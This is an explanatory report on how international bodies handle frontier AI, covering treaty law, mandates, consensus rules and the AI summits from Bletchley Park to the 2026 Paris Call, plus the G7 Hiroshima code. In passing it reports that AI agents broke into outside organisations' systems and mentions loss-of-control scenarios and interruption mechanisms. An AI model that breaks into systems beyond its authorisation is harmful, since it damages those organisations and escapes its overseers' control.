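# Multilateral bodies on frontier AI: how discussion becomes, or fails to become, binding agreement

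## How international bodies discuss, draft and bind

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. People can use a general-purpose model for many tasks, from writing software to summarising case law, without retraining it for each. A model at the frontier today will probably have fallen behind it in a year or two, which makes it difficult to write lasting rules about such models.

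Governments treat frontier AI as an international matter because a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, develop the leading models, while people almost everywhere use them and live with the consequences. A model that helps someone break into a computer network also works as well across a border as within one. And a government that restrains only its own developers may fear that foreign developers will take the lead. So officials meet at summits, at the UN and in smaller groups of like-minded states. Most of these meetings end with a statement, but very few produce rules that bind states.

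### Three kinds of work

A body deliberates when its members exchange views or assess evidence without being asked to write rules. It drafts when its members write a text for adoption. A state is bound only when it accepts obligations under international law, which each state does for itself, usually some time after the meeting. The resulting documents look much alike, with a preamble and numbered paragraphs, and news reports tend to call all of them agreements.

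Some negotiated texts are political declarations, which governments endorse without accepting legal obligations. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, states from both sides of the Cold War set out principles for security and cooperation in Europe, and specified that the accord could not be registered with the United Nations. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, read that clause as a signal that international law did not govern the accord. The governments that agreed principles on managing forests in 1992 made the same point explicitly by putting "Non-Legally Binding" in the title. Voluntary commitments, which are promises by companies or governments that no law obliges them to keep, are often looser still.

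A binding text can also require very little. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer of 1985 was a treaty, yet most of its substantive commitments were general exhortations. The labour agreement attached to the North American free trade deal was similarly vague, obliging its parties to "provide for high labor standards". Sometimes a vague treaty is a first step. A framework convention sets out general duties, and later protocols (treaties attached to an earlier one) or national measures fill in the details. Two years after the Vienna Convention, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which set precise and elaborate rules on ozone-depleting chemicals.

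### What makes a text a treaty

Article 2 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as "an international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed by international law", and adds "whatever its particular designation". A document's name therefore does not determine whether it is a treaty. The UN Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* has entries for agreements, conventions, charters, protocols, declarations, memoranda of understanding and exchanges of notes, and any of these may be a treaty.

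Whether a document is a treaty depends on whether the parties meant it to be legally binding. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a guide for governments, that intention must be clear from the document itself, and a political commitment is not enough. The UN Charter obliges member states to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat, whose staff examine the submissions. They once declined to register a framework for an association of parliamentarians because they found that it created no rights or obligations enforceable under international law. But registration cannot turn a document into a treaty if it was not one already, according to the handbook.

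Abbott and colleagues say that lawyers presume the opposite, that a significant agreement between states is binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. The two positions lead to different results only when a text doesn't indicate whether it is binding, and careful drafters avoid this. To show that a text is a treaty, they use the language of obligation, call it a convention, and include clauses on signature, ratification and entry into force.

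The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, has been working on agreements that are not legally binding. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, reported the working definition that the Commission's drafting committee had reached that spring: a written agreement between states or international organisations that does not of itself give anyone rights or duties in international law, or bind them legally in some other way. The committee avoided treaty vocabulary, using "participants" instead of "parties" and "adoption" instead of "conclusion". It left to a later commentary the question of what happens when one participant thinks a document is binding and another does not.

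Without a treaty, a state cannot bring legal claims or use legal remedies against another state that breaks its word, though it can still complain and apply political pressure. Abbott and colleagues considered it an open question how much this matters in practice, but added that the care governments take over wording suggests they believe it matters. Non-binding texts can also have legal effects. Declarations can shape what states do and expect until the practice becomes customary law or leads to a later treaty, and some members of the Commission noted that a non-binding agreement can help show how its participants understand a treaty they already have.

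Only states, and international organisations with the capacity to make treaties, can be parties to one. Because a company cannot be a party, a treaty on frontier AI would reach a developer only through the laws of a state that had joined it.

### From mandate to entry into force

A treaty starts with a mandate, the decision that creates a body or renews its work. The mandate sets out what the body may do, by when and by what vote. Delegates then negotiate, usually over a draft in which they add square brackets around the words they dispute.

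Adopting a treaty ends the negotiation and fixes the wording, but it does not make anyone a party. For example, the UN General Assembly adopted a convention on negotiable cargo documents on 15 December 2025, but according to the UN Treaty Collection, it was not due to open for signature in Accra until the second half of 2026.

Multilateral treaties usually provide for signature subject to ratification. Under those terms, the United Nations handbook explains, a state that signs takes on no positive obligations. But Article 18 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* forbids it to defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

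Ratification is the act by which a state that has signed a treaty agrees to be bound by it. The gap between signing and ratifying gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. Even after parliament approves, the government must deposit a formal instrument with the treaty's depositary to complete ratification. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 550 multilateral treaties. There is generally no deadline, so a government can sign and then delay ratification indefinitely. A state that did not sign can accede, a single step with the same legal effect as ratification. States may also attach reservations, which exclude or change part of the treaty for themselves, unless the treaty prohibits them or they are incompatible with its purpose.

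Then comes entry into force, the moment at which the treaty starts to bind. The drafters choose the trigger, and the handbook's examples differ a good deal:

- The refugee protocol of 1967 needed six states.
- The Rome Statute of 1998, which created the International Criminal Court, needed sixty.
- The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs every state on a list in its annex, which gives each of them a veto over the start.
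- The tropical timber agreement of 2006 needed twelve producer governments with at least 60 per cent of the votes in its annex, and ten consumer governments accounting for 60 per cent of imports.

If a treaty has no entry-into-force clause, the Vienna Convention requires all the negotiating states to consent before it takes effect. The timber formula is relevant to AI because a simple count of ratifications could bring a treaty into force among countries with no frontier developers to regulate. Once in force, the treaty binds only its parties, which must perform it in good faith and may not use their domestic law to excuse a failure to do so.

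### Obligation, precision and delegation

Whether a text binds is only part of what a reader needs to know about it. Abbott and colleagues compare international arrangements on three dimensions, which together they call legalization. Obligation means that a rule or commitment legally binds the states or other actors concerned, so that others may judge their behaviour under the general rules and procedures of international law. Precision means that the rules define unambiguously the conduct they require, authorise or forbid. Delegation means that third parties, such as courts or agencies, have authority to implement, interpret and apply the rules, to settle disputes and possibly to make further rules. Each is a matter of degree, and each can rise or fall without the others. Reduced to high and low, their coding of some familiar cases looks like this:

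| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone, 1987 | High | High | Low |
| Vienna ozone convention, 1985 | High | Low | Low |
| Agenda 21, the UN plan for sustainable development, 1992 | Low | High | Moderate |
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Low | High | Low |
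| Group of Seven | Low | Low | Low |

The two-value coding is crude, as they admit, and elsewhere in the article they call the Helsinki text only "moderately precise". The coding still helps correct the habit of asking only whether a text is "real law".

Drafters can soften an obligation in several ways while keeping the treaty form. They can make it conditional. The UN climate convention, for example, requires parties to limit emissions, but only after considering their own national priorities and circumstances. Drafters can also include a right to withdraw. Most arms control agreements let a party leave if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

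Precision matters more in international rules than in domestic law because few international rules have a court to interpret them. A national legislature can write "drive carefully" and leave the courts to work out what that means, but a vague international duty mostly gets its meaning from the governments it is supposed to restrain. Where a court or agency does have the power to interpret a rule, vagueness gives that body more discretion. In 1998 the United States wanted to avoid any broad delegation to the future International Criminal Court, so it asked for clear and specific definitions of each offence. *The Concept of International Delegation* concludes more generally that high precision, a mark of strong legalization, may also be a mark of low delegation. The scores for obligation, precision and delegation therefore should not be added together.

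The scheme deliberately does not measure how demanding a rule is, since a declaration and a treaty can have identical content. It also leaves out whether states comply, because the evidence on compliance needs separate treatment. A low score is not necessarily a failure. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) argue that governments, firms and activists often prefer softer arrangements and have reasons to.

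### The verb in the mandate

A mandate limits what a text can become before anyone drafts it, and much of that limit depends on the mandate's verb. A clear example is the *Decision for the establishment of a Programme of Work* (2009) of the Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva for arms control talks. It set up four working groups with different tasks. The group on nuclear disarmament was to "exchange views and information on practical steps". The group on fissile material, which is used in nuclear explosives, was to "negotiate a treaty" banning its production for weapons. The group on outer space was to "discuss substantively, without limitation". The group on assurances to states without nuclear weapons was also to discuss, but "with a view to elaborating recommendations", possibly including some on a binding instrument. For three further topics, the Conference appointed only a coordinator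 to seek members' views on how to deal with them.

Delegates negotiated this wording closely. Reaching Critical Will, a group that follows disarmament talks, compared the draft that led to this decision with an earlier proposal. On nuclear disarmament, the earlier proposal called for "substantive discussions", while the later draft called for an exchange of views on practical steps, including approaches to possible future work. On outer space, the later draft only added the words "without limitation".

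The verb in a group's mandate limits its work mainly by giving delegates grounds to object. If the mandate is to "exchange views", others will tell any delegate who proposes treaty language that the group has no authority to take it up, and the chair will find it hard to disagree. A mandate to "consider" a subject is hardly stronger, though it does set the topic. "Formulate elements" lets the group write down the building blocks of an instrument, but usually leaves open whether the instrument would bind. "Elaborate" means to work out a text, and its force depends on the noun that follows, because a group can elaborate recommendations as easily as a convention. Only a mandate to "negotiate" a treaty settles the legal form in advance, and even that cannot guarantee a treaty. The future of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons depends on a few of these words, and the talks' mandate comes up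 for decision in November 2026.

A mandate can also fix the starting point. The fissile material group was to work from a March 1995 document, which spared delegates an argument over where to start but also kept in place the outcome of an earlier one.

### Consensus and voting

UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Concludes Second Part of 2009 Session* (2009) credited the 2009 decision with ending a twelve-year deadlock. Members still had to settle procedural matters, chiefly who would chair the groups and when they would meet, and the Conference decides these by consensus too. In August, UN Geneva (2009) reported, Japan observed that the Conference could not implement its own consensus decision, and the United Kingdom complained that the obstruction now concerned a practical issue rather than a policy. By September, members had still not agreed on the implementing document.

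Consensus means adoption without formal objection. It is a little easier to reach than a unanimous vote, because a government that dislikes a text can stay silent and let it pass. But a single government can block a decision by objecting, at any stage from the mandate to the rotation of chairs.

Article 9 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* requires all the states that drew up a text to consent to its adoption, except at an international conference, where two thirds of those present and voting suffice unless the same majority chooses another rule. Voting prevents a single state from blocking the text, but outvoted states can still decline to become parties. If the treaty was meant to address those states' conduct, the majority has achieved little beyond an adopted text. Consensus produces a text that every state can accept, but often because the drafters have removed any provision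 that a state found unacceptable.

States sometimes get around a veto by adopting a weaker legal instrument. When the United Kingdom blocked a European social charter, the other members of the European Community bypassed the unanimity rule and adopted a softer instrument among themselves to guide later legislation. The example, which Abbott and colleagues mention only in a footnote, shows that governments can to some extent avoid a strict decision rule by accepting a weaker text.

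### Six questions for each case

These tools reduce to six questions that fit any body, whatever it calls itself.

1. Who convened it?
2. Who may join?
3. What does the mandate allow?
4. Who holds the pen?
5. How does it decide?
6. What follows adoption?

Whoever writes the first draft decides what everyone else will argue about. In the International Law Commission's work on non-binding agreements, a special rapporteur, the member in charge of the topic, proposed six draft conclusions. The drafting committee spent six meetings on them. According to Fife, members cut paragraphs, merged provisions and replaced terms, and finished with five conclusions that covered the issues in the original six. At a treaty conference, the chair or a secretariat may write the first draft, or a state may bring a complete one.

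The Northport Conference on Frontier AI is a hypothetical body that the government of a mid-sized country convened at a summit after a faulty AI system disrupted hospitals in several states. No UN resolution created it, so it has no inherited rules of procedure and no budget beyond what the host will pay, and a change of government in the host country could end it.

Forty states accept the invitation, but one of the two countries that are home to the leading developers stays away. Companies may attend and speak but have no part in decisions. Although the body can produce a text for forty governments, its membership already prevents that text from covering all frontier AI development.

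Its mandate is to "consider and formulate elements of an instrument on reporting serious AI incidents, without prejudging its legal nature", and to report back in eighteen months. Members may draft text but have no authority to conclude a treaty. The chair, a diplomat from the host country, writes the text with help from four officials on loan. Under her draft, states "shall" report an incident within 72 hours to a joint office with power to investigate.

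The conference decides by consensus. One delegation cannot accept a 72-hour reporting deadline, so it becomes the less precise "without undue delay". Another will not accept foreign investigators, so a list of contact points replaces the joint office, and states delegate almost no authority. A third objects to "shall". The conference therefore adopts a paper saying that states "should" report incidents to one another's contact points without undue delay, and the host announces an agreement. The paper changes nothing in law, and governments would have to agree a new mandate before anything could change.

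Suppose they do, that this mandate is to negotiate a treaty, and that the conference may adopt it by two thirds of those present and voting. The missing country is still absent. Thirty-six states vote, so the text needs 24 votes. It gets 27, with "shall" and the 72 hours restored. Twenty states sign, and sixteen of them ratify over the next four years. To enter into force, the treaty needs fifteen ratifications, including those of both countries that are home to the leading developers. The missing country is one of the two, so the treaty is not in force and may never be. If the drafters had accepted any fifteen ratifications, the treaty would now bind sixteen states, but developers in the missing country would still have no duty to report under it.

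## The AI summits, from Bletchley Park to the Paris Call of 2026

The best-known talks between governments on frontier AI have taken place at summits with no basis in a treaty or UN resolution. For each summit, one government offers to host, chooses the guests, sets the agenda and circulates a draft statement. No permanent secretariat checks afterwards what each participant did. The next host can drop any item, and so far every host has changed the summit's name.

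These summits also decide differently from the disarmament bodies in Geneva. The host can publish a statement with a list of the governments that endorsed it, so it does not need consensus and no state can block a text outright. A host that badly wants a particular signature may still soften the wording to get it. A government that dislikes the result can stay off the list with few consequences. At all four summits, the texts that governments endorsed were political declarations.

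### Bletchley Park and the scientific report

The United Kingdom held the first of these meetings, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Ministers from 28 countries and the European Union met technology executives, academics and civil-society groups. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had invited China over objections from within his own party. Every government at the summit, including those of the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

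The Bletchley Declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Its signatories resolved to identify shared risks and develop policies in response, while accepting that national approaches may differ. The declaration sets no deadlines and imposes no duties on companies. According to The Logic's *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation*, Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, acknowledged that there was no consensus on how, when or even whether the risks would materialise. The governments agreed to support a new scientific network to monitor the field.

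On the second day Sunak met a smaller group of governments and companies, without China, and they agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. As host, Sunak could include China in a broader meeting and still keep the discussion of testing to a smaller group, which a UN body could not easily have done.

The summit also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. Sunak's government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, to lead it. About thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated a member to an advisory panel, and the British AI institute provided the secretariat. Around a hundred experts contributed to the first full edition. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February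 2026, each shortly before a summit.

Bengio's report may describe what AI systems can do, what could go wrong and how well the known safeguards work, but it may not recommend policy. For example, it can state that developers' tests often fail to predict how a model will behave once people use it, but it cannot propose that governments require better tests. This limit makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to nominate experts to the same panel. The writers control the text, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. Having approved a summary, a government finds it awkward to dispute the findings later. No government has approved Bengio's report, so governments can dispute it more easily. The UN has since set up its own scientific panel on AI. The host of each summit decides whether the report is discussed there.

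### Seoul and the companies' promises

South Korea and the United Kingdom jointly hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It was smaller than the first, and some leaders, including Canada's Justin Trudeau, attended by video link (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Finyear's *IA : création de l'INESIA* lists the eleven that adopted the leaders' Seoul Declaration: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. All are wealthy democracies or close partners of such countries. China took part in the ministers' session on the second day but did not join the 27 countries and the EU that endorsed the ministerial statement. In that statement, ministers pledged to work on shared thresholds for severe risks and to put forward proposals before the next summit.

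The most specific text of the summit series was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed in Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Zhipu is based in China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, two countries whose governments did not adopt the Seoul Declaration. Four more companies joined later.

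Each company promised to do the following:

- assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated
- explain how it would keep a model's risks below those thresholds, and what it would do if it could not
- publish a safety framework covering all this before the next summit, in France.

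A company might decide, as its threshold, that it will not accept a model that gives a person without scientific training serious help in making a biological weapon. It tests for that ability during development. If the model has it, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and tests again. If the safeguards fail, the commitments require the company, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy the model.

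That last promise is a strong one for competing companies to make, but each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. Under the commitments, companies should consider input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", but each company decides when that is. A company may also withhold information that would increase risk, or whose commercial sensitivity is out of proportion to the public benefit. On Abbott and colleagues' scale, the commitments have no legal obligation and no delegation, and their precision depends on each company's framework. An outsider could easily check only whether a framework had appeared by February 2025.

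The French hosts left any follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks in time for Paris out of the summit programme, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. In December 2025, ten months after that deadline, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted published frameworks from twelve of the twenty companies that had signed by then.

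A company can also publish a weak framework. In 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the same number of frameworks against risk-management practices in other safety-critical industries, and the results ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. SaferAI's criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so a company could score badly without having broken a promise. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing details of its safety tests until weeks later. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

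### Paris, February 2025

France renamed the third meeting the AI Action Summit and held it on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the final text as released by the Canadian Prime Minister's Office, records participants from more than 100 countries. Its priorities include wider access to AI, avoiding market concentration, and effects on jobs and the environment. It lists safety among the qualities AI should have, which are to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The statement does not include the shared risk thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul.

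Some preparatory work had been more pointed. A working group on governance, which included seven technology companies and ten civil-society organisations, met for seven months before the summit. According to *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), by the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, the group's co-chairs called for a collective response to stop a frenetic race from becoming a "race to the bottom". But they said from the start that governance did not have to mean regulation and could consist of codes of conduct, voluntary commitments or shared good practice. ICT4Peace read this as an attempt to make state-led governance more palatable to sceptics, including the new US administration.

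If so, the attempt failed. The numbered list that the Prime Minister of Canada published has 58 states, including China and India but not the United States or the United Kingdom. Counts of the signatories differ for mundane reasons. The copy in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* lists Estonia twice, omits Cambodia and adds UNESCO, the UN and the European Commission. Press reports gave a total of 60 or slightly more.

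The United States and Britain, which did not sign the declaration, seem to have had opposite objections. The United States gave no immediate explanation, but its vice-president, JD Vance, complained at the summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", although the declaration contained no regulation. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* quotes a British spokesperson, via the Guardian, who agreed with much of the declaration but thought that it lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not address the harder questions about national security. Olson, a columnist, suspected in *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe* that the real American motive was fear of China, whose company DeepSeek had just released a cheap and capable model, but the administration did not confirm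 this.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India changed the name again, to the AI Impact Summit. By then the names were easy to confuse, and the Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026) refers to the "India AI Action Summit". The event was the first of the series in a developing country and by far the largest. Heads of government and the chief executives of the leading developers attended, and a trade exhibition was open to the public.

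More than eighty governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Most of its seven themes concern spreading the benefits of AI, and one covers secure and trusted systems. The declaration sets no obligations but points to voluntary initiatives, such as a shared collection of tools for making AI trustworthy. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could then endorse the declaration without contradicting him because the text created no such governance.

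Several leading developers also made new promises, but on different subjects from those in Seoul. They agreed to share anonymised statistics on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages. Both promises are useful, especially in a country with as many languages as India, but neither would stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

### The Paris Call

France made its next attempt outside the summit series. On 9 November 2026, the day before the Paris Peace Forum opened, President Emmanuel Macron gathered about fifty people in Paris and by video to discuss the risks of frontier AI. Concern had grown over the summer after AI agents broke into the systems of outside organisations, and Macron had already brought leaders and AI companies together at the G7 summit in Evian in June. According to the French presidency's communiqué, which ABC Color's *Macron reúne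 a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) relays at length, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom joined him. The US treasury secretary also took part, as did representatives of the UN and the OECD, executives from seven companies, researchers and civil-society groups. The communiqué mentions nobody from the EU's institutions, although the EU has the most extensive AI legislation of any region represented.

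The meeting ended with a declaration, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). In its preamble, the signatories say that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. They list earlier efforts they mean to build on, including the G7's Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and the Security Council's September meeting on AI. The list, which is not exhaustive, omits France's own summit of February 2025, as well as those at Bletchley Park and New Delhi.

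Three commitments follow.

**Evaluation.** Policymakers, researchers and developers are to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, using existing arrangements, including the international network of government AI institutes. ABC Color reports that evaluators would focus on malicious use, particularly in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public repository. Each company now describes its tests in its own way, so a common format would let outsiders compare models.

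**Responsibility.** Developers commit to informing the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, letting qualified independent experts evaluate the models, building in ways to interrupt them, and strengthening internal oversight. Policymakers commit to clarifying who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

On information-sharing, signatories promise better early warnings and reports of serious incidents, including cyber incidents and possible losses of control. They will also study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Governments plan secure channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of reprisal.

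These promises differ in strength. A developer could give independent experts access to a model next week, and people would notice if it refused. Building a common framework requires agreement among many parties, and the text sets no deadline. Liability for damage is mostly a matter for legislatures, so a president or prime minister who signs needs parliament to keep the promise. The promise to "study" a mechanism is the weakest, because signatories can keep it by studying the mechanism and then rejecting it.

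Libnanews (2026) notes that the communiqué contains no timetable for implementation and no system of sanctions. *Regulación de la IA*, in the Argentine newspaper Diario Huarpe, reports that the declaration names no international authority that could order a company to suspend a model. Developers would restrict or halt their own systems. It also describes an unresolved dispute over access, in which researchers want to examine models in depth and companies argue that too much openness would expose vulnerabilities and sensitive data.

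In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, objected that there were no regulators to follow up on the declaration and that voluntary standards had already failed. He did not object to anything in the text itself. The Seoul record supports him on follow-up. It is less clear that the standards failed completely, since twelve companies published frameworks that they might otherwise have kept private or never written.

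Macron claimed in a post, which NDTV (2026) reproduces, to have secured commitments "from everyone". The signatures show otherwise. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), a Turkish report based on the Canadian government's announcement, gives the full list:

- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
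- **Civil-society and research organisations:** AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI.

Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom and the United States took part without signing the declaration. (Global News counts Japan among the endorsers, but the official list does not.) Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese prime minister, supported more exchanges on evaluating risks but stressed, according to Libnanews, that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. The British account of the meeting, *PM call with President Macron of France* (UK Government, 2026), does not mention the declaration. It records that the prime minister offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute and planned to put AI at the top of the agenda when the United Kingdom chairs the G20 in 2027. President Trump had told the UN General Assembly in September that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control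 AI, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026).

BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also names China, Google and Meta as important absentees. Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI all signed in Seoul but are missing from the Paris list. Only five of the ten companies on that list were among Seoul's original sixteen: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Some of the newcomers are known for specialist image, video or translation systems rather than for the most capable general-purpose models. The declaration remains open to new signatories.

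According to the French presidency, the declaration was the first to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response. That is true only on a narrow reading, since companies had already made joint promises in Seoul and agreed on testing with governments at Bletchley Park. The Paris Call does put governments and companies under the same detailed text, with separate duties for each. Macron went further in an interview reported in Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). He spoke of creating the beginnings of regulation for frontier AI, but nothing in the Paris Call regulates anyone until a legislature acts on it.

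### Did the summits drift?

Critics accuse the series of having begun with safety and ended up promoting the AI industry, and they have good evidence for Paris in 2025. Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and The Logic reports that he pitched France as a site for data centres because it had surplus nuclear power. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* charges that the organisers "excised" risk rather than just giving it a lower priority. Companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around the city, at events that the participants had hastily arranged themselves, while discussion of the International AI Safety Report took place in a back room. The summit's name was also in dispute. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called it "the third summit on AI safety", although she too had come with an investment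 plan, worth €200 billion.

The defence is that a safety summit for thirty governments was never going to produce worldwide rules, and that most countries would only come to discuss AI if the agenda included access, jobs and investment. On this view the later summits brought more governments into the conversation and gave officials the habit of working together. The number of endorsements did rise, but the promises became vaguer as it did:

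| Text | Who endorsed it | Most specific promise on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Support a scientific research network |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20 | Set risk thresholds and publish a framework by February 2025 |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 states and several international bodies | Make AI safe, secure and trustworthy |
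| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | More than 80 governments | Share voluntary tools for trustworthy AI |
| Paris Call, 2026 | 6 states, 10 companies and 4 other organisations | Open models to independent experts and publish results in one place |

Five texts are too few to prove that broader agreement makes a text vaguer, and France had chosen its broader agenda before anyone signed. But the American record is consistent with that explanation. The United States did not sign a mild statement in Paris, and a year later it endorsed one that was compatible with rejecting global governance altogether.

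There is better evidence that the summits built habits of cooperation, though it mostly dates from the safety-focused ones. When Canada and the United Kingdom linked their AI safety institutes, the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* described the partnership as building on the Bletchley Declaration. France cited the priorities of the Seoul Declaration when it set up its own institute shortly before the Paris summit. The later summits were useful mainly because they brought officials together. Canada and Japan signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the margins of the Paris summit, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but diplomats had negotiated that treaty elsewhere. Canadian and Norwegian ministers discussed cooperation on the margins of the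 New Delhi summit, though they could have met without it, perhaps at a later date.

The critics are right about the agenda, and the defenders are right that the meetings had some value beyond their texts, but neither account explains why safety came back in 2026 through other channels. In September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counted 22 endorsements, none from the United States, China, the United Kingdom or France. The call's supporters want mandatory testing before release, and ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. Seven weeks later Macron, who had not endorsed that call, cited it in his own. He had used one meeting to attract investors, and now used another to ask companies for independent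 testing, after a year in which the risks had become much harder to ignore.

Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. Its government could ask the signatories of the Seoul commitments and the Paris Call to report on what they have done, but neither text requires the government to request such reports or the signatories to provide them.

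## The G7 code of conduct and the network of AI safety institutes

Some voluntary promises come with regular reporting. In 2023 the Group of Seven (G7) agreed a code of conduct for AI developers, and it later asked the OECD to collect companies' accounts of how they follow it. The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part in its meetings. The group has no charter or permanent secretariat, and its presidency passes to another member each year. Abbott and colleagues rated the G7 low on obligation, precision and delegation. Even so, its members agreed the code in about five months.

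### From Hiroshima to a code

The G7 leaders set up the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, according to the National Law Review, about six months after ChatGPT became public. The members' digital and technology ministers and their officials did the drafting, with Japan as chair. The ministers issued a statement on 7 September, and on 30 October the leaders "welcomed" two documents, a set of eleven guiding principles and a more detailed code. The leaders signed neither document, and the *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) includes both as attachments.

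Under the code, a developer of advanced AI should:

- identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and after release, using both internal and independent testing
- watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse once a system is in use
- publish what its systems can and cannot do, and share information about incidents
- adopt and disclose policies for managing risk, and invest in security
- help people recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks, where this is technically feasible
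- support safety research, technical standards and work on problems such as climate change and disease
- protect personal data and intellectual property.

Under the code, developers should also avoid systems that undermine democratic values or human rights. AGORA's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023), an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, summarises this as a prohibition, although nobody has the power to enforce it. Companies should apply the code "in line with a risk-based approach", according to the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023). This means taking more care where the danger is greater, and each company judges that for itself.

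The seven governments could agree so quickly mainly because they had to do very little themselves. The code is addressed to companies, so it required no changes to law or parliamentary ratification. Some of those companies had already accepted much of its content. Inflection AI, an American developer, noted in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code built on commitments made at the White House in July.

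A voluntary code also left each government free to regulate as it liked. VentureBeat pointed out that President Biden issued an executive order on AI on the day the code was announced, while the EU was still finishing its AI Act. Japan had only until December to finish the code under its own presidency. A larger group would probably have taken longer, and if China had taken part, negotiating the passage on democratic values could have taken up most of the five months.

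### What companies tell the OECD

The leaders had promised to review both texts as the technology changed, and *Documents of Achievement*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, repeats the promise. But at first nobody had the job of checking whether companies followed the code. Italy took this up during its G7 presidency in 2024. According to the UK government (2024), the G7's digital and technology working group asked the OECD to develop ways to monitor the code's voluntary application. The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in ten countries and launched it on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

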